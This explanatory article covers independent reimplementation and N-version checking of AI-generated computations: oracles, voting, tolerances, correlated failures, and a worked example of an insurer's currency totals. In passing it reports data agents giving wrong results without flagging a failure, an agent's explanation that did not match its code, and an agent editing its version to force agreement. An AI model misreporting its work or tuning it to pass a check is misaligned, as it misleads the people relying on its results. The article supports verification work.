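# Independent reimplementation and N-version checking of AI-generated computations

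## Checking a computation by having it written again

Independent reimplementation is a way to check a computation whose right answer nobody knows. A second author writes the program again from the same description of the task, without seeing the first program, and someone compares the two outputs. N-version programming does this with any number N of programs, and often selects the output by vote. Software engineers developed both ideas around 1980 for human-written programs. They have come back because AI systems now carry out many long computations that few people have time to check by hand, and can also write the second program cheaply.

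Suppose an insurer wants to know how much it paid out, in euros, from 2016 to 2025. It asks a coding agent, which is a language model in a software harness that lets it write, run and correct code by itself. The payments are in dollars, and the file of yearly exchange rates has no row for 2020 because that year's rate is in a separate correction file. The agent matches payments to rates with an inner join, which keeps only the rows whose year occurs in both files, so every payment from 2020 is dropped. The code runs without an error message, and the agent returns a total that leaves out the 2020 payments. Nobody at the insurer knows the true total to compare it with.

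The insurer is invented, but real agents make this mistake. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe an agent that lost a year of data in an inner join. In another case, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without specifying which rows matched. Each row was paired with all five rows in the other ranking, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. Yan and colleagues also examined 580 runs on three benchmarks in which one data agent, DS-STAR, scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. The benchmarks contain 1,054 tasks, so nearly two in five ended this way. All the runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the share would differ with another model.

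### A second program in place of an oracle

In software testing, an oracle is a trusted source of the right output for a given input, such as a published table of values or an expert who works the case by hand. Many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, and this is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, quotes an old description of the hardest cases as programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place". The program that computes the insurer's total is one of these.

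Barr and colleagues credit Davis and Weyuker (1981) with the pseudo-oracle, a second program for the same task, written by a different team or in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs, f₁ and f₂, on an input x, accepts the output if f₁(x) = f₂(x), and rejects it otherwise.

The survey judges test oracles against the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts every right output. The pseudo-oracle is neither, because it accepts a wrong output whenever both programs return the same wrong value, and rejects a right output whenever the other program is the faulty one. A false rejection may take an afternoon to investigate, but a false acceptance goes unnoticed, so the method's value depends on how rare false acceptances are.

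Some ways of testing a program without an oracle don't require a second program. Testers can look for a metamorphic relation, which is a rule that must hold between several runs of the same program. For example, a program for the exponential function should return results for a and −a that multiply to 1, whatever the value of a. Such rules miss any error that doesn't break them. If the insurer checked that the ten yearly totals add up to the total for the decade, the check would pass because 2020 is missing from both sides.

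### Versions, faults and failures

A specification is the written statement of what a program must compute. The insurer's specification is one sentence and a list of files. A version is a complete program that an author writes from the specification without seeing the other versions, and reimplementing a computation means writing a new version of it. The agents in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reimplement computations from published social science. Each agent receives a description of a study's methods, the original data and a set of empty result tables, and must write its own code to fill the tables. It may not consult the original code or the paper.

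A fault is a mistake in the program text, and a failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. The inner join is a fault that causes a failure on this exchange-rate file because the file has gaps, but the program would return the right total on a file without them. A fault can therefore go undetected through any number of tests if none of their inputs trigger a failure.

Suppose two more agents write versions for the insurer. One agent's program looks up the rate for each year in turn and stops with an error at 2020, so the agent searches for the missing rate and finds the correction file. Its total is right and differs from the first agent's. The other agent keeps every payment, leaves the rate blank for 2020, and adds up the column with a function that skips blanks. Its program looks quite unlike the inner-join program but returns the same wrong total. A coincident failure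 occurs when two versions fail on the same input. If they also return the same wrong value, the failure is called an identical wrong output, and comparing the two versions will show agreement.

Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) explain in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the idea came from hardware, where engineers had long run several copies of a component side by side. Copies protect against wear, since two chips seldom burn out at the same moment, but not against a mistake in a program, because every copy contains it. N-version programming therefore requires separate authors to write the versions.

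People hoped that separate authorship would bring failure independence, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another version fails on it. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, two independent versions both fail on one in a million. But separately written versions might not fail independently, because two authors who find the same part of a task hard may both get it wrong, however carefully they are kept apart.

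### Rerunning, reviewing and asking

Several cheaper checks resemble reimplementation, and people sometimes report them under the same name.

If the insurer runs the first agent's program again, it gets the same total to the cent. A rerun can expose a changed input file or an unfixed random seed, but not a mistake in the join, because it repeats the same join. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on memory in AI models that control robots, is careful to distinguish rerunning code from reimplementing it. For one experiment, it reports a byte-by-byte comparison of files and a fresh run of the test suite, and says that these checks did not recompute the result. For another, it reports a reimplementation with no shared code. It also notes that agreement between two separate implementations "rules out an arithmetic slip but not an error both implementations share".

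A reviewer who reads the code could catch the inner join by asking whether both files cover every year. But the line itself looks ordinary, and a reader who follows the author's solution tends to adopt the author's assumptions. Reading the agent's explanation instead of its code is worse. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example in which trial accounts were left out according to the explanation but included in the query that ran.

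A language model can do the reviewing, but if it traces the program without running it, it adds mistakes of its own. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) catalogues these mistakes. Models miscount the length of a list or step through a loop in the wrong direction, and sometimes they follow every step correctly but then report a final result that doesn't match those steps.

The quickest check is to ask a model whether the answer is right. DS-STAR does something like this repeatedly as it works, but its checks still missed the 405 silent errors. A model's verdict also gives the person in charge nothing to compare, whereas writing the computation again produces a second total that they can compare with the first.

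Reimplementation also misses errors that all the versions share. If the rate in the correction file is wrong, every version that uses the file will be wrong by the same amount. If the insurer meant "claims settled" but wrote "claims paid", even careful authors will all compute the wrong thing. A reviewer who knows the business might notice either mistake, so a second version is better as an addition to review than as a replacement for it.

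### Detecting an error and outvoting it

If two versions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three versions, a system can take a majority vote, using the output that more than half of them return, and continue without interruption. Engineers call this masking the error.

Some well-known early systems only detected errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson's report of a 1986 experiment, describes two that had a safe fallback when their programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs running on different microprocessors. If their outputs stayed too far apart for a set time, the system disconnected and the crew turned to backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs for signals around Gothenburg, and any difference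 between them turned the lights red.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, worked out the odds for the two arrangements. Let p be the chance that a version contains no fault, and assume pessimistically that faulty versions always fail in the same way. Three versions under a majority vote are then safe if at least two are free of faults, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

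If each version is correct with probability p and the versions fail independently, a pair that stops at any disagreement is safe with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)², because it is unsafe only if both versions are faulty.

| Chance that one version has no fault | Three versions, majority vote | Two versions, stop at disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

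The pair has a lower risk than the triple in every row, with one fewer program. The triple's risk is 1 + 2p times the pair's, which approaches three times as the versions get better. In the top row the vote is no better than a single program, and with less reliable versions it would be worse. But when the pair's programs disagree, it can only stop, without giving an answer. The formulas also assume that a fault in one version makes a fault in another no more likely, which is optimistic.

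For most computations an AI system delivers to a person, it is fine to stop when versions disagree. Unlike an aircraft's control software, the insurer's calculation doesn't have to keep running, so the insurer can hold the figure back until somebody finds out why two totals differ. A vote could even have hurt the insurer, because two of the three versions above, the inner-join program and the blank-skipping program, agree and would outvote the only program that found the missing rate.

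### Why the method appeals to overseers of AI

A person who reviews an AI system's code has to follow it, which gets harder as the code gets longer and the system more skilled. Comparing the totals from two separately written versions doesn't require following the code. Whoever writes the second version can be less skilled than whoever wrote the first, as long as they make mistakes in different places.

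Comparing two implementations catches an error only when they don't both make the same mistake. Suppose the producer fails on 1% of inputs and the checker on 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.1% of inputs, so the comparison reduces undetected errors from 1% of inputs to at most 0.1%. They will disagree on about 10.8% of inputs, mostly because of the checker's errors, and somebody has to investigate each disagreement. If the checker instead fails wherever the producer does, and with the same wrong value, the comparison catches none of the producer's errors.

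Knight and Leveson report that early advocates of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. They even mention a suggestion to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. They also describe a use very close to checking AI-generated computations, in which testers run two versions on huge numbers of test cases and count every matching output as correct, without an oracle. Knight and Leveson point out that all of these arguments depend on identical wrong outputs being very rare.

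For decades, cost kept most people from trying N-version programming. N versions cost about N times as much as one, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a June 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code. The student programmers in the 1986 experiment logged an average of nearly 48 hours per version reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) write in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that cost and disappointing gains in reliability confined the method to a few high-assurance fields. Language models have removed much of the cost. Ron and colleagues had 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language each write the same program, and got 48 versions good enough to study.

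Researchers already use this check in ordinary work. In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026), Claude Code wrote most of the scripts for one analysis, and GPT-6 Astra, a model from another company, independently recalculated the results. The system in *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the check on a larger scale to build test questions for AI agents from company filings and legal documents. One agent works out a reference answer, another derives it again from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's conclusions, and a third compares the two. The comparison exposed a defect in the task itself, rather than a slip by the second agent, in 5.9% of the candidate finance questions and 16.2% of the candidate law questions.

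"Agreement is not proof", Chen and colleagues write, so their comparing agent also reopens the evidence and checks premises that both analyses may share. Further reviews follow before a task is finished. Two people with a finance background then examined 186 finished finance tasks and found substantive problems in 12, 9 of which concerned the fairness of the scoring. That is a good result, but it reflects the whole series of checks, so it gives little indication of what the second derivation achieved by itself.

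The method has been in doubt since at least the 1986 experiment, in which programs written by people working separately failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. AI-written versions could be worse in this respect, since two samples from one model effectively have the same author, and different models learn from much the same text. Ron and colleagues found that the failures of their 48 versions were not independent either, although majority voting still lowered the average number of failures. A second version may now take little effort to produce, but it is worth having only if AI-written versions differ enough in their mistakes, which depends on how often two of them fail on the same input and how often they then return the same wrong value.

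## How a reimplementation check is carried out

A careless procedure can carry a mistake from one version into the next, so how often two versions make the same mistake depends partly on how people run the check. Someone fixes the task and the data, has a second author write a version without seeing the first, screens that version, runs both on the same inputs, compares the outputs, and traces any difference to its cause.

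### Fixing the specification and the data

The insurer's one-sentence specification leaves open whether refunds count as negative payments, and whether to round each payment to the cent or only the total. Two careful authors could guess differently, and their versions could then return different totals even though neither author made a mistake. The insurer should therefore decide such points before anybody writes a version.

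The specification should say what to compute and leave the method to the author. If it says "join the payments to the rates by year", every author who follows it may lose the data for 2020. Such instructions can easily get into the specification when somebody asks the first agent to summarise the task for the second, since the summary may include choices the first agent made. For the same reason, both authors should start from the original files and not from the first agent's cleaned-up copy. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows later whether they used the same data.

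Authors will still find gaps in the specification. In the 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson took questions from their student programmers only by email, so that nobody would accidentally reveal information in conversation. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to all the programmers. They had already rewritten the specification once, after an earlier experiment ran into ambiguities. That preparation matters because teams can ask many questions. Bishop reports an average of 150 per team in one NASA experiment and 11 in a later one elsewhere. A coding agent may pick an interpretation without asking, so it helps to have it list its assumptions for the person in charge, who keeps the list from the other author.

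### Keeping the second author apart

The second author must not see the first author's code, outputs or conversation. For a coding agent, that means a new session in an empty folder, with no access to the first agent's notes, tests or saved memory. The prompt shouldn't mention the first total, even as a hint about the expected size. The person who writes the prompt can also leak information. If they know the first answer, they may run the second agent several times and keep the run that looks right because it matches. Any rule for discarding a run should therefore be set before the first run.

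Authors can work in isolation and still use ordinary references. Knight and Leveson let their students consult textbooks and mathematicians, reasoning that two separate companies might well use the same books. Ron and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with coding agents, gave each agent the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples, a function for comparing real numbers, and a short note on formats and the programming language. They didn't suggest an algorithm or supply a code skeleton.

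These rules prevent copying, but separate implementations can still contain the same mistakes. Some of the 1986 programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other, yet their programs had faults in common.

### Screening the version and choosing inputs

A short acceptance test removes versions that plainly don't work. Ron and colleagues checked that the Pascal and Rust programs compiled, then required every version to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson also used 200 cases but generated a different set for each program, because a single set could have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

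Both experiments had a trusted reference program to supply the right outputs. The insurer has none, but it can work out the outputs for a few tiny cases by hand. It shouldn't take the expected outputs from the first version, because the second agent would then revise its code until it reproduced them, mistakes included. A wrong acceptance test can also put the same fault into every version. Bishop reports that this happened in the Project on Diverse Software, in which three teams wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. An incorrect test left a common fault in programs that everyone took to be perfect.

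The fact that code runs does not show that it is correct. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) checked 216 units of database code that AI had converted from one database system to another. Only 108 were demonstrably correct when compared with the original system, and the paper concludes that a clean installation is weak evidence that the converted code is correct.

The next step is to choose inputs for the main comparison. The insurer only needs agreement on its own payment file, but made-up files can expose faults that this file doesn't trigger. Those faults matter if the insurer will use the program again next year. Useful boundary cases include a year with no exchange rate, a year with two, a payment dated 31 December and a refund. If the made-up files are small, somebody can also work out the right total on paper.

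Random inputs are a good supplement when a program has many possible inputs, but it takes a lot of them. One of Knight and Leveson's programs used the wrong index to look up a coordinate, which seems a gross mistake, but it caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests. A program with that fault alone has a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Comparison needs more inputs than testing against an oracle, because some failures stay hidden. Brilliant and Knight, in *Testing Software Using Multiple Versions*, worked out how many more. Let p be the probability that a fault causes a failure on a random input, and let r, the overlap ratio, be the share of those failures on which every other version returns the same wrong output. A tester with an oracle needs 1/p inputs on average to expose the fault. A tester who can only compare versions needs, at worst,

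1 / ((1 − r)p).

Testing against an oracle takes about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that causes one failure in a million inputs. Comparing two versions takes more, depending on r, the share of those failures in which the other version gives the same wrong output. It takes 6 million inputs if r is 0.5 and 150 million if r is 0.98. If r is 1, comparison cannot expose the fault. Partial overlap therefore mostly adds computing time, and comparison remains a reasonable way to find faults unless the overlap is nearly complete.

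### Comparing the outputs

All versions must run on identical inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a missing output as a failure, but a critic wanted to count only wrong outputs. They answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, under the critic's rule, a program that aborted every time would be perfectly reliable.

Comparing as much output as possible is best, because two programs that return only yes or no must agree whenever both are wrong. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) built a reliability model around this difference between agreeing and being correct. In their 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested programs that decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They compared 241 values per test, only one of which was the yes-or-no launch decision.

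Exact matching suits counts, names and categories. Before matching, a script can put both outputs into the same form by sorting the rows, converting dates to one format and using one code for missing values. Sorting is harmless in a table of payments but would hide an error in a ranking, where the order is part of the answer. A language model can judge whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing, but its verdicts may be inconsistent. In tests by Grynets and colleagues, a model acting as judge gave a different verdict on 16.2% of items when run again, even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable.

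Comparing numbers with decimals requires a tolerance, because computers store most such numbers only approximately. McGrogan and Widel (2026), in *The Problems Surrounding Rounding*, add the same four numbers in two orders: −1/3, 22/7, −1,234,567,891 and 1,234,567,890. Starting from the small numbers gives 1.8095238209, and starting from the large ones gives 1.8095238095. The second sum is accurate, but the first is slightly off because the computer loses the last digits of a small fraction when it adds the fraction to a number above a billion. Rounding both sums to nine decimal places, a common remedy, still leaves them different, but rounding to six makes them match.

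A tolerance can be absolute, such as one cent, or relative, such as a millionth of the value. It should be only as wide as rounding error requires, and the person in charge should set it before seeing the outputs. If the insurer's total is €400 million, a relative tolerance of 0.1% allows a difference of €400,000, so a version that left out a €300,000 claim would pass. Bishop reports that in a later test of the reactor programs, comparison missed a small calculation error because it was within the specified tolerance.

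The outputs of two programs that use random numbers won't match even if both programs are correct. Giving them the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence, works only if they use the same generator, and programs in different languages often don't. The checker can instead draw the random numbers once and give them to both programs as a data file, or compare averages over many runs and allow for chance. If each program makes 10,000 runs whose results have a standard deviation of 50, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 from chance alone, so a fault that shifts one average by 1 could easily go unnoticed.

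Some tasks have several right answers, so two correct programs may disagree. For example, each may find a different root of the same equation. Pullum's *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications* lists the lack of a good way to handle such tasks among the main practical limits of N-version programming. Sometimes the specification can remove the choice, for example by asking for all the roots in ascending order. Otherwise the tester can check each answer by putting it back into the equation, or compare a property that all right answers share, such as the length of the shortest route instead of the route itself. Voting on each part of an answer separately is risky because it can combine parts of different right answers into a wrong one. In Bishop's example of a railway junction, a program may stop either of two trains and let the other pass, but all the signals must follow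 the same choice.

### When two correct programs disagree

A tolerance works when small differences stay small. Many programs compare a number with a threshold and do different things on either side of it, so a small difference can become a large one. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that correct programs can produce completely different outputs in this way, and that nothing can guarantee consistent decisions when the numbers have finite precision.

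A specification might call for a program that computes the average temperature at a weather station, and that switches to a neighbouring sensor if the station's own sensor has drifted by more than 0.3 degrees over three months. The measured drift is 0.1 degrees in each month. Program A adds the three monthly figures as decimals, while program B counts in whole tenths of a degree and divides by ten at the end.

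| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Total drift | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.30000000000000004 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.3 |
| Is it more than 0.3? | Yes | No |
| Sensor used | Neighbour | Original |
| Average temperature | 15.1 | 14.2 |

The sums differ by far less than any thermometer could measure, but the final answers differ by 0.9 degrees. Since the drift measurements are approximate, either choice of sensor is defensible. A third program might not resolve the disagreement. It could agree with B at this threshold and differ from it at the next, leaving three different answers and no majority even though none of the programs is faulty.

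Rounding before the comparison only moves the problem to a different threshold. If both programs treat anything up to 0.301 as equal to 0.3, they will agree here but may disagree on a drift very close to 0.301. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives a theorem from Brilliant and colleagues that shows no rounding rule can fix this. A rule that always gave close values the same result would have to give 1 and 2 the same result, then 2 and 3, and so on, until every number had the same result and the rule was useless.

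A program can report that a comparison was close. Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each version send a "confidence signal" with its output, so that the voter can ignore versions that came too near a threshold. If a check doesn't have to finish within milliseconds, a person can look at the flagged cases, or change the input slightly and see whether the answer jumps. Knight and Leveson tried to prevent such problems by giving every programmer the same function for comparing real numbers to limited precision, but four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but the cosine barely changes near zero degrees, so small angles that differ can look equal. Knight and Leveson counted this as a fault because better numerical analysis would have prevented it.

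Some threshold disputes come from units of measurement rather than computer arithmetic. McGrogan and Widel describe the grading of side effects in clinical trials, where a blood calcium level of 3.4 mmol/L falls in grade 3. The same level in the other customary unit is 13.6 mg/dL, which falls in grade 4 because that grade begins above 13.5 mg/dL. Two programmers who work in different units will assign different grades to the same patient until the specification names one unit.

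### Comparing intermediate results

When final outputs differ, intermediate results show where the versions diverge. The insurer can compare the two versions' yearly totals and find that they differ only in 2020. It can then count the payments left after each step and see that one version has none for 2020 after the join, which narrows the disagreement from ten years of payments to one line of code.

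Comparing intermediate results can also reveal errors that don't show in the final output. If a program raises an alarm when any of several conditions is true, a wrong value for one condition doesn't affect the alarm whenever another is true. Two versions may produce the same alarm output for thousands of inputs while computing different values for the conditions.

Prescribing many intermediate results in the specification makes the versions line up from the start, but it also makes them less diverse. An experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used a 64-page specification with checkpoints at which the versions had to produce particular values. The experimenters admitted that by setting these checkpoints they had in effect chosen the intermediate values for the programmers. They also found that programmers tended to implement an algorithm given as a figure by following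 it from top to bottom. The system could repair a failed version with internal values from the others, so the experimenters banned "underground" variables, which the checkpoints didn't cover. Knight and Leveson concluded that the designs were practically identical. If so, it is unsurprising that comparing them exposed few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson were answering critics from that same group. Bishop is less sure that checkpoints do much harm, because most faults in such experiments arose inside particular functions or from misunderstandings of the specification. A cautious compromise is to prescribe only the results the user wants anyway, such as the yearly totals. Once both versions are finished and saved, the tester can add code to print any other values that both versions compute.

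### Settling a disagreement

When two programs disagree, reviewers should check the comparison first. An old file, a mismatched column or a different unit can make two correct programs look inconsistent, and these problems are quick to rule out. Grynets and colleagues also examine the measuring instrument before the system under test. If the difference is real, there are several ways to resolve it.

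A majority vote among three or more versions is the fastest way to settle a disagreement, and voting is also used in the easier practice of taking many samples from one model. But a vote picks an answer without showing why the versions differ. Bishop compares experiments that handled disagreements in different ways. In the later test of the reactor programs, the testers analysed all three programs after every discrepancy, and comparison found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, a fault counted as found only if a majority outvoted it, and voting found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. Voting doesn't account for the whole gap, because the programs differed too and the reactor testers also removed faults and tested again. Still, a vote among three versions will miss a fault that two of them share.

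When two versions disagree, a third can break the tie, provided its author works from the specification and doesn't know about the dispute. An agent asked which of two totals is right is acting as a reviewer and may favor the one that looks more plausible.

For most computations, a hand calculation on a small input is more convincing. The tester cuts the data down to the smallest file on which the versions still disagree. For the insurer, that might be one payment from 2020 and the two rate files. Anyone can look up the rate and multiply, and the result shows which version is wrong and why. If the calculation depends on a point the specification doesn't settle, neither author is at fault. The insurer must then decide what it meant and send the correction to every author.

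Sometimes none of this resolves the difference, because the data are ambiguous or the computation can't be reduced to something a person can follow. The honest course is then to withhold the figure or to report both values and say that the difference is unresolved.

Editing one version until it matches the other defeats the check. If the insurer tells the second agent that its total is too high and asks it to find the problem, the agent can replace its careful lookup with an inner join, and the totals will match to the cent. Agreement is evidence that the first total is right only if agreement would have been less likely had that total been wrong. After this kind of editing, the versions match whether the first total is right or wrong. The editing also removes the discrepancy, which was the only sign of an error.

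Programmers who need the versions to agree before they can finish a job are under some pressure to change one to match the other. McGrogan and Widel advise them to find out first whether a discrepancy comes from the computer's arithmetic or from a real difference in the calculation. The safest practice is to save both original versions and record each disagreement with its cause. Programmers should change a version only when something besides the other version's output, such as the specification or a hand calculation, shows that it is wrong. They should then test the corrected version on new inputs, because the correction partly explains its agreement on the old ones.

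## What agreement and disagreement between versions prove

If the insurer's two versions produce different totals and the specification allows only one answer, at least one version is wrong, however similar or different their authors are. Matching totals are evidence that the total is right, but they don't prove it, because both versions may contain the same mistake. The strength of that evidence depends on how often versions of this kind are wrong together.

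### How far to trust an agreed answer

Take two versions and one input. Let a be the probability that both are right, q the probability that both are wrong, and s the probability that two wrong outputs match. If only one version is right, the outputs differ. The versions therefore agree with probability a + qs, and

P(correct given agreement) = a / (a + qs).

Suppose each version is right 90% of the time and the two fail independently. Then a is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and q is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If one in ten pairs of wrong outputs matches, the versions agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.001, so about 0.12% of agreed answers are wrong. A single version is wrong 10% of the time, which is about eighty times as often.

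If both versions remain 90% accurate but fail together more often, with q = 0.07 and s = 0.6, each fails alone on 3% of inputs, which leaves a = 0.87. Wrong agreement then has probability 0.042, and about 4.6% of agreed answers are wrong, roughly half the 10% error rate of a single version.

| Both wrong (q) | Wrong outputs match (s) | Versions agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
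| 0.01 | 0.1 | 81.1% | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.07 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.07 | 0.6 | 91.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.07 | 1 | 94.0% | 7.4% |

In this table, the versions that agree most often are also the most likely to be wrong when they agree. Frequent agreement can come from good versions or from shared mistakes, and telling which requires some known correct answers. Frequent disagreement is easier to interpret because at least one version must be wrong each time. If two versions disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 5%.

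Agreement is also weaker evidence when the versions are less reliable. If two versions fail independently but each is right only 60% of the time, about 4.3% of agreed answers are wrong, even when two wrong answers match only 10% of the time (s = 0.1).

Shared failures also make disagreements harder to settle. If the insurer traces a disagreement to a fault in the first version, the second version's total may also be wrong. With independent failures and s = 0.1, it is wrong about 9% of the time. With q = 0.07 and s = 0.6, it is wrong 48% of the time, because many disagreements are now between two wrong answers. The insurer should therefore check the second version for faults before adopting its total.

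### When two wrong outputs match

The probability q counts all coincident failures, where versions fail on the same input, but a comparison can miss only the fraction s in which they return the same wrong output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, distinguishes these from coincident failures with different outputs, but treats both as system failures because a flight-control program may have no fallback when its versions disagree. The insurer can hold the figure back when two totals differ, so that kind of failure requires some investigation, and only an identical wrong output does real harm. Experiments that count every coincident failure therefore overstate the risk for someone who stops at any disagreement.

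The size of s depends partly on how many wrong outputs are possible. If two faults are unrelated and each is equally likely to produce any of k wrong values, then s = 1/k. A total in cents could be wrong in millions of ways, so two unrelated bugs will hardly ever produce the same wrong total. A long table of numbers can be wrong in even more ways. A yes-or-no output can be wrong in only one way, so s is 1.

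A shared misconception can make s large however long the output is, as with the insurer's inner-join and blank-skipping programs. A question with one tempting wrong answer can have a similar effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The assumption that s is small often goes unstated. *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions* (Lee and Eckhardt, 1987) notes that testers who use several versions to detect one another's errors assume that identical wrong outputs are very rare compared with other errors. If that assumption is false, the versions will look more reliable than they are.

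*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a case in which matching results were badly wrong. A program compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and computed each of seven counts twice, once in Python from the source files and once by database queries on a graph of more than two million facts. All seven pairs matched, but three of the counts were wrong. The worst was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both calculations gave 932, but a later check against the objects' histories gave 220. Both calculations had imported the same list of status codes meaning "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit". The other codes included the one for docking, so a spacecraft that docked with another and later landed counted as a contradiction between the catalogues.

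These were not two versions by the standard of separate authorship, because they shared the code that contained the mistake. A third check, using a validation tool, could not confirm the counts because it selected the same records from the same graph. It returned 3,564 results, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, but that match would have appeared whether the counts were right or wrong.

Rovai then showed three language models the existing code and asked for an independent second check of the faulty count. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 reproduced the wrong number. When the prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 still did. The evidence comes from one pipeline and one kind of mistake, but it is a good reason to hide the first program from the second author rather than just ask for independence.

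*RENESIS* (2026), a paper on a chip-design tool with two implementations, argues that the classical objection to N-version programming doesn't apply to its method. The objection is that correlated errors spoil a vote, but the developers don't take a vote and use disagreement only to detect errors. This is a fair defence of disagreement, which proves there is an error however correlated the versions are. The defence doesn't extend to agreement, because correlated errors also raise q and s. The paper acknowledges that both implementations can return the same wrong answer, and the developers reserve a set of circuits, never used during development, to catch such cases.

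### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Rovai's two calculations had a common source, but versions can fail together without one. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how. It treats each version as a random choice from all the programs that a given kind of author might write from a specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program chosen this way fails on input x. For the insurer's task, θ would be close to zero on a payment file with a complete table of rates, and much higher on a file whose table has a gap.

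On any one input, keeping the authors apart works exactly as people hoped. Two separately chosen versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and learning that one has failed doesn't change the odds for the other. But users rarely know how difficult their input is. For an input X drawn at random, the probability that both versions fail is

E[θ(X)²] = E[θ(X)]² + Var(θ(X)),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from a set that never occurs in use.

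Suppose each version fails with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each then fails on one input in a thousand overall. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is 100 times as often. The first failure shows that the input is hard, which raises the chance of a second failure from 0.1% to 10%. A third version would reduce joint failures only tenfold more, because it also has a 10% chance of failing on the hard inputs.

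Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with two coins that don't affect each other. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions, which always apply to both coins, are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if their results were independent.

In this model, versions can fail rarely and still be far from independent. If better authors halve θ on the hard inputs in the example above, double failures are still 100 times more likely than independence predicts. If they instead remove nine-tenths of the hard inputs, the multiple rises to 1,000, even though double failures become ten times rarer. The multiple is therefore a poor measure of danger, and people who rely on the check should look at the probability of double failure instead.

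*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a second version helps even less. There are five possible inputs and four possible programs, and a randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability about 0.00003. In the example, both fail with probability 0.0037, so the second program prevents only a little over a third of the first one's failures.

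Varying difficulty can also produce the less reassuring of the two 90% pairs from earlier. Suppose a seventh of tasks are hard, each version fails on a hard task with probability 0.7, and neither fails on an easy one. Each version is then right 90% of the time, and both are wrong on 7% of tasks. With s = 0.6, the error after agreement is 4.6%, as before. That figure averages over easy tasks, where every agreed answer is right, and hard tasks, where roughly 77% of agreed answers are wrong. On a hard task, both versions are right with probability 0.09 and agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.49 × 0.6, or about 0.29.

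The insurer has only one payment file and doesn't know which group it belongs to. But it can look for signs that the task is hard, such as a gap in the exchange rates, a changed file format or an unusual kind of payment. If it finds one, it should trust agreement less than the average suggests.

When language models make numerical estimates, the correlation between their errors also depends on whether it is measured within a single question or across the whole set. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines repeated estimates of uncertain quantities. Two samples from one model are practically uncorrelated when their errors are measured from the average error on each question. Across questions, the typical correlation is about 0.9 on three of the four question sets, because most of the error on a question recurs in every sample.

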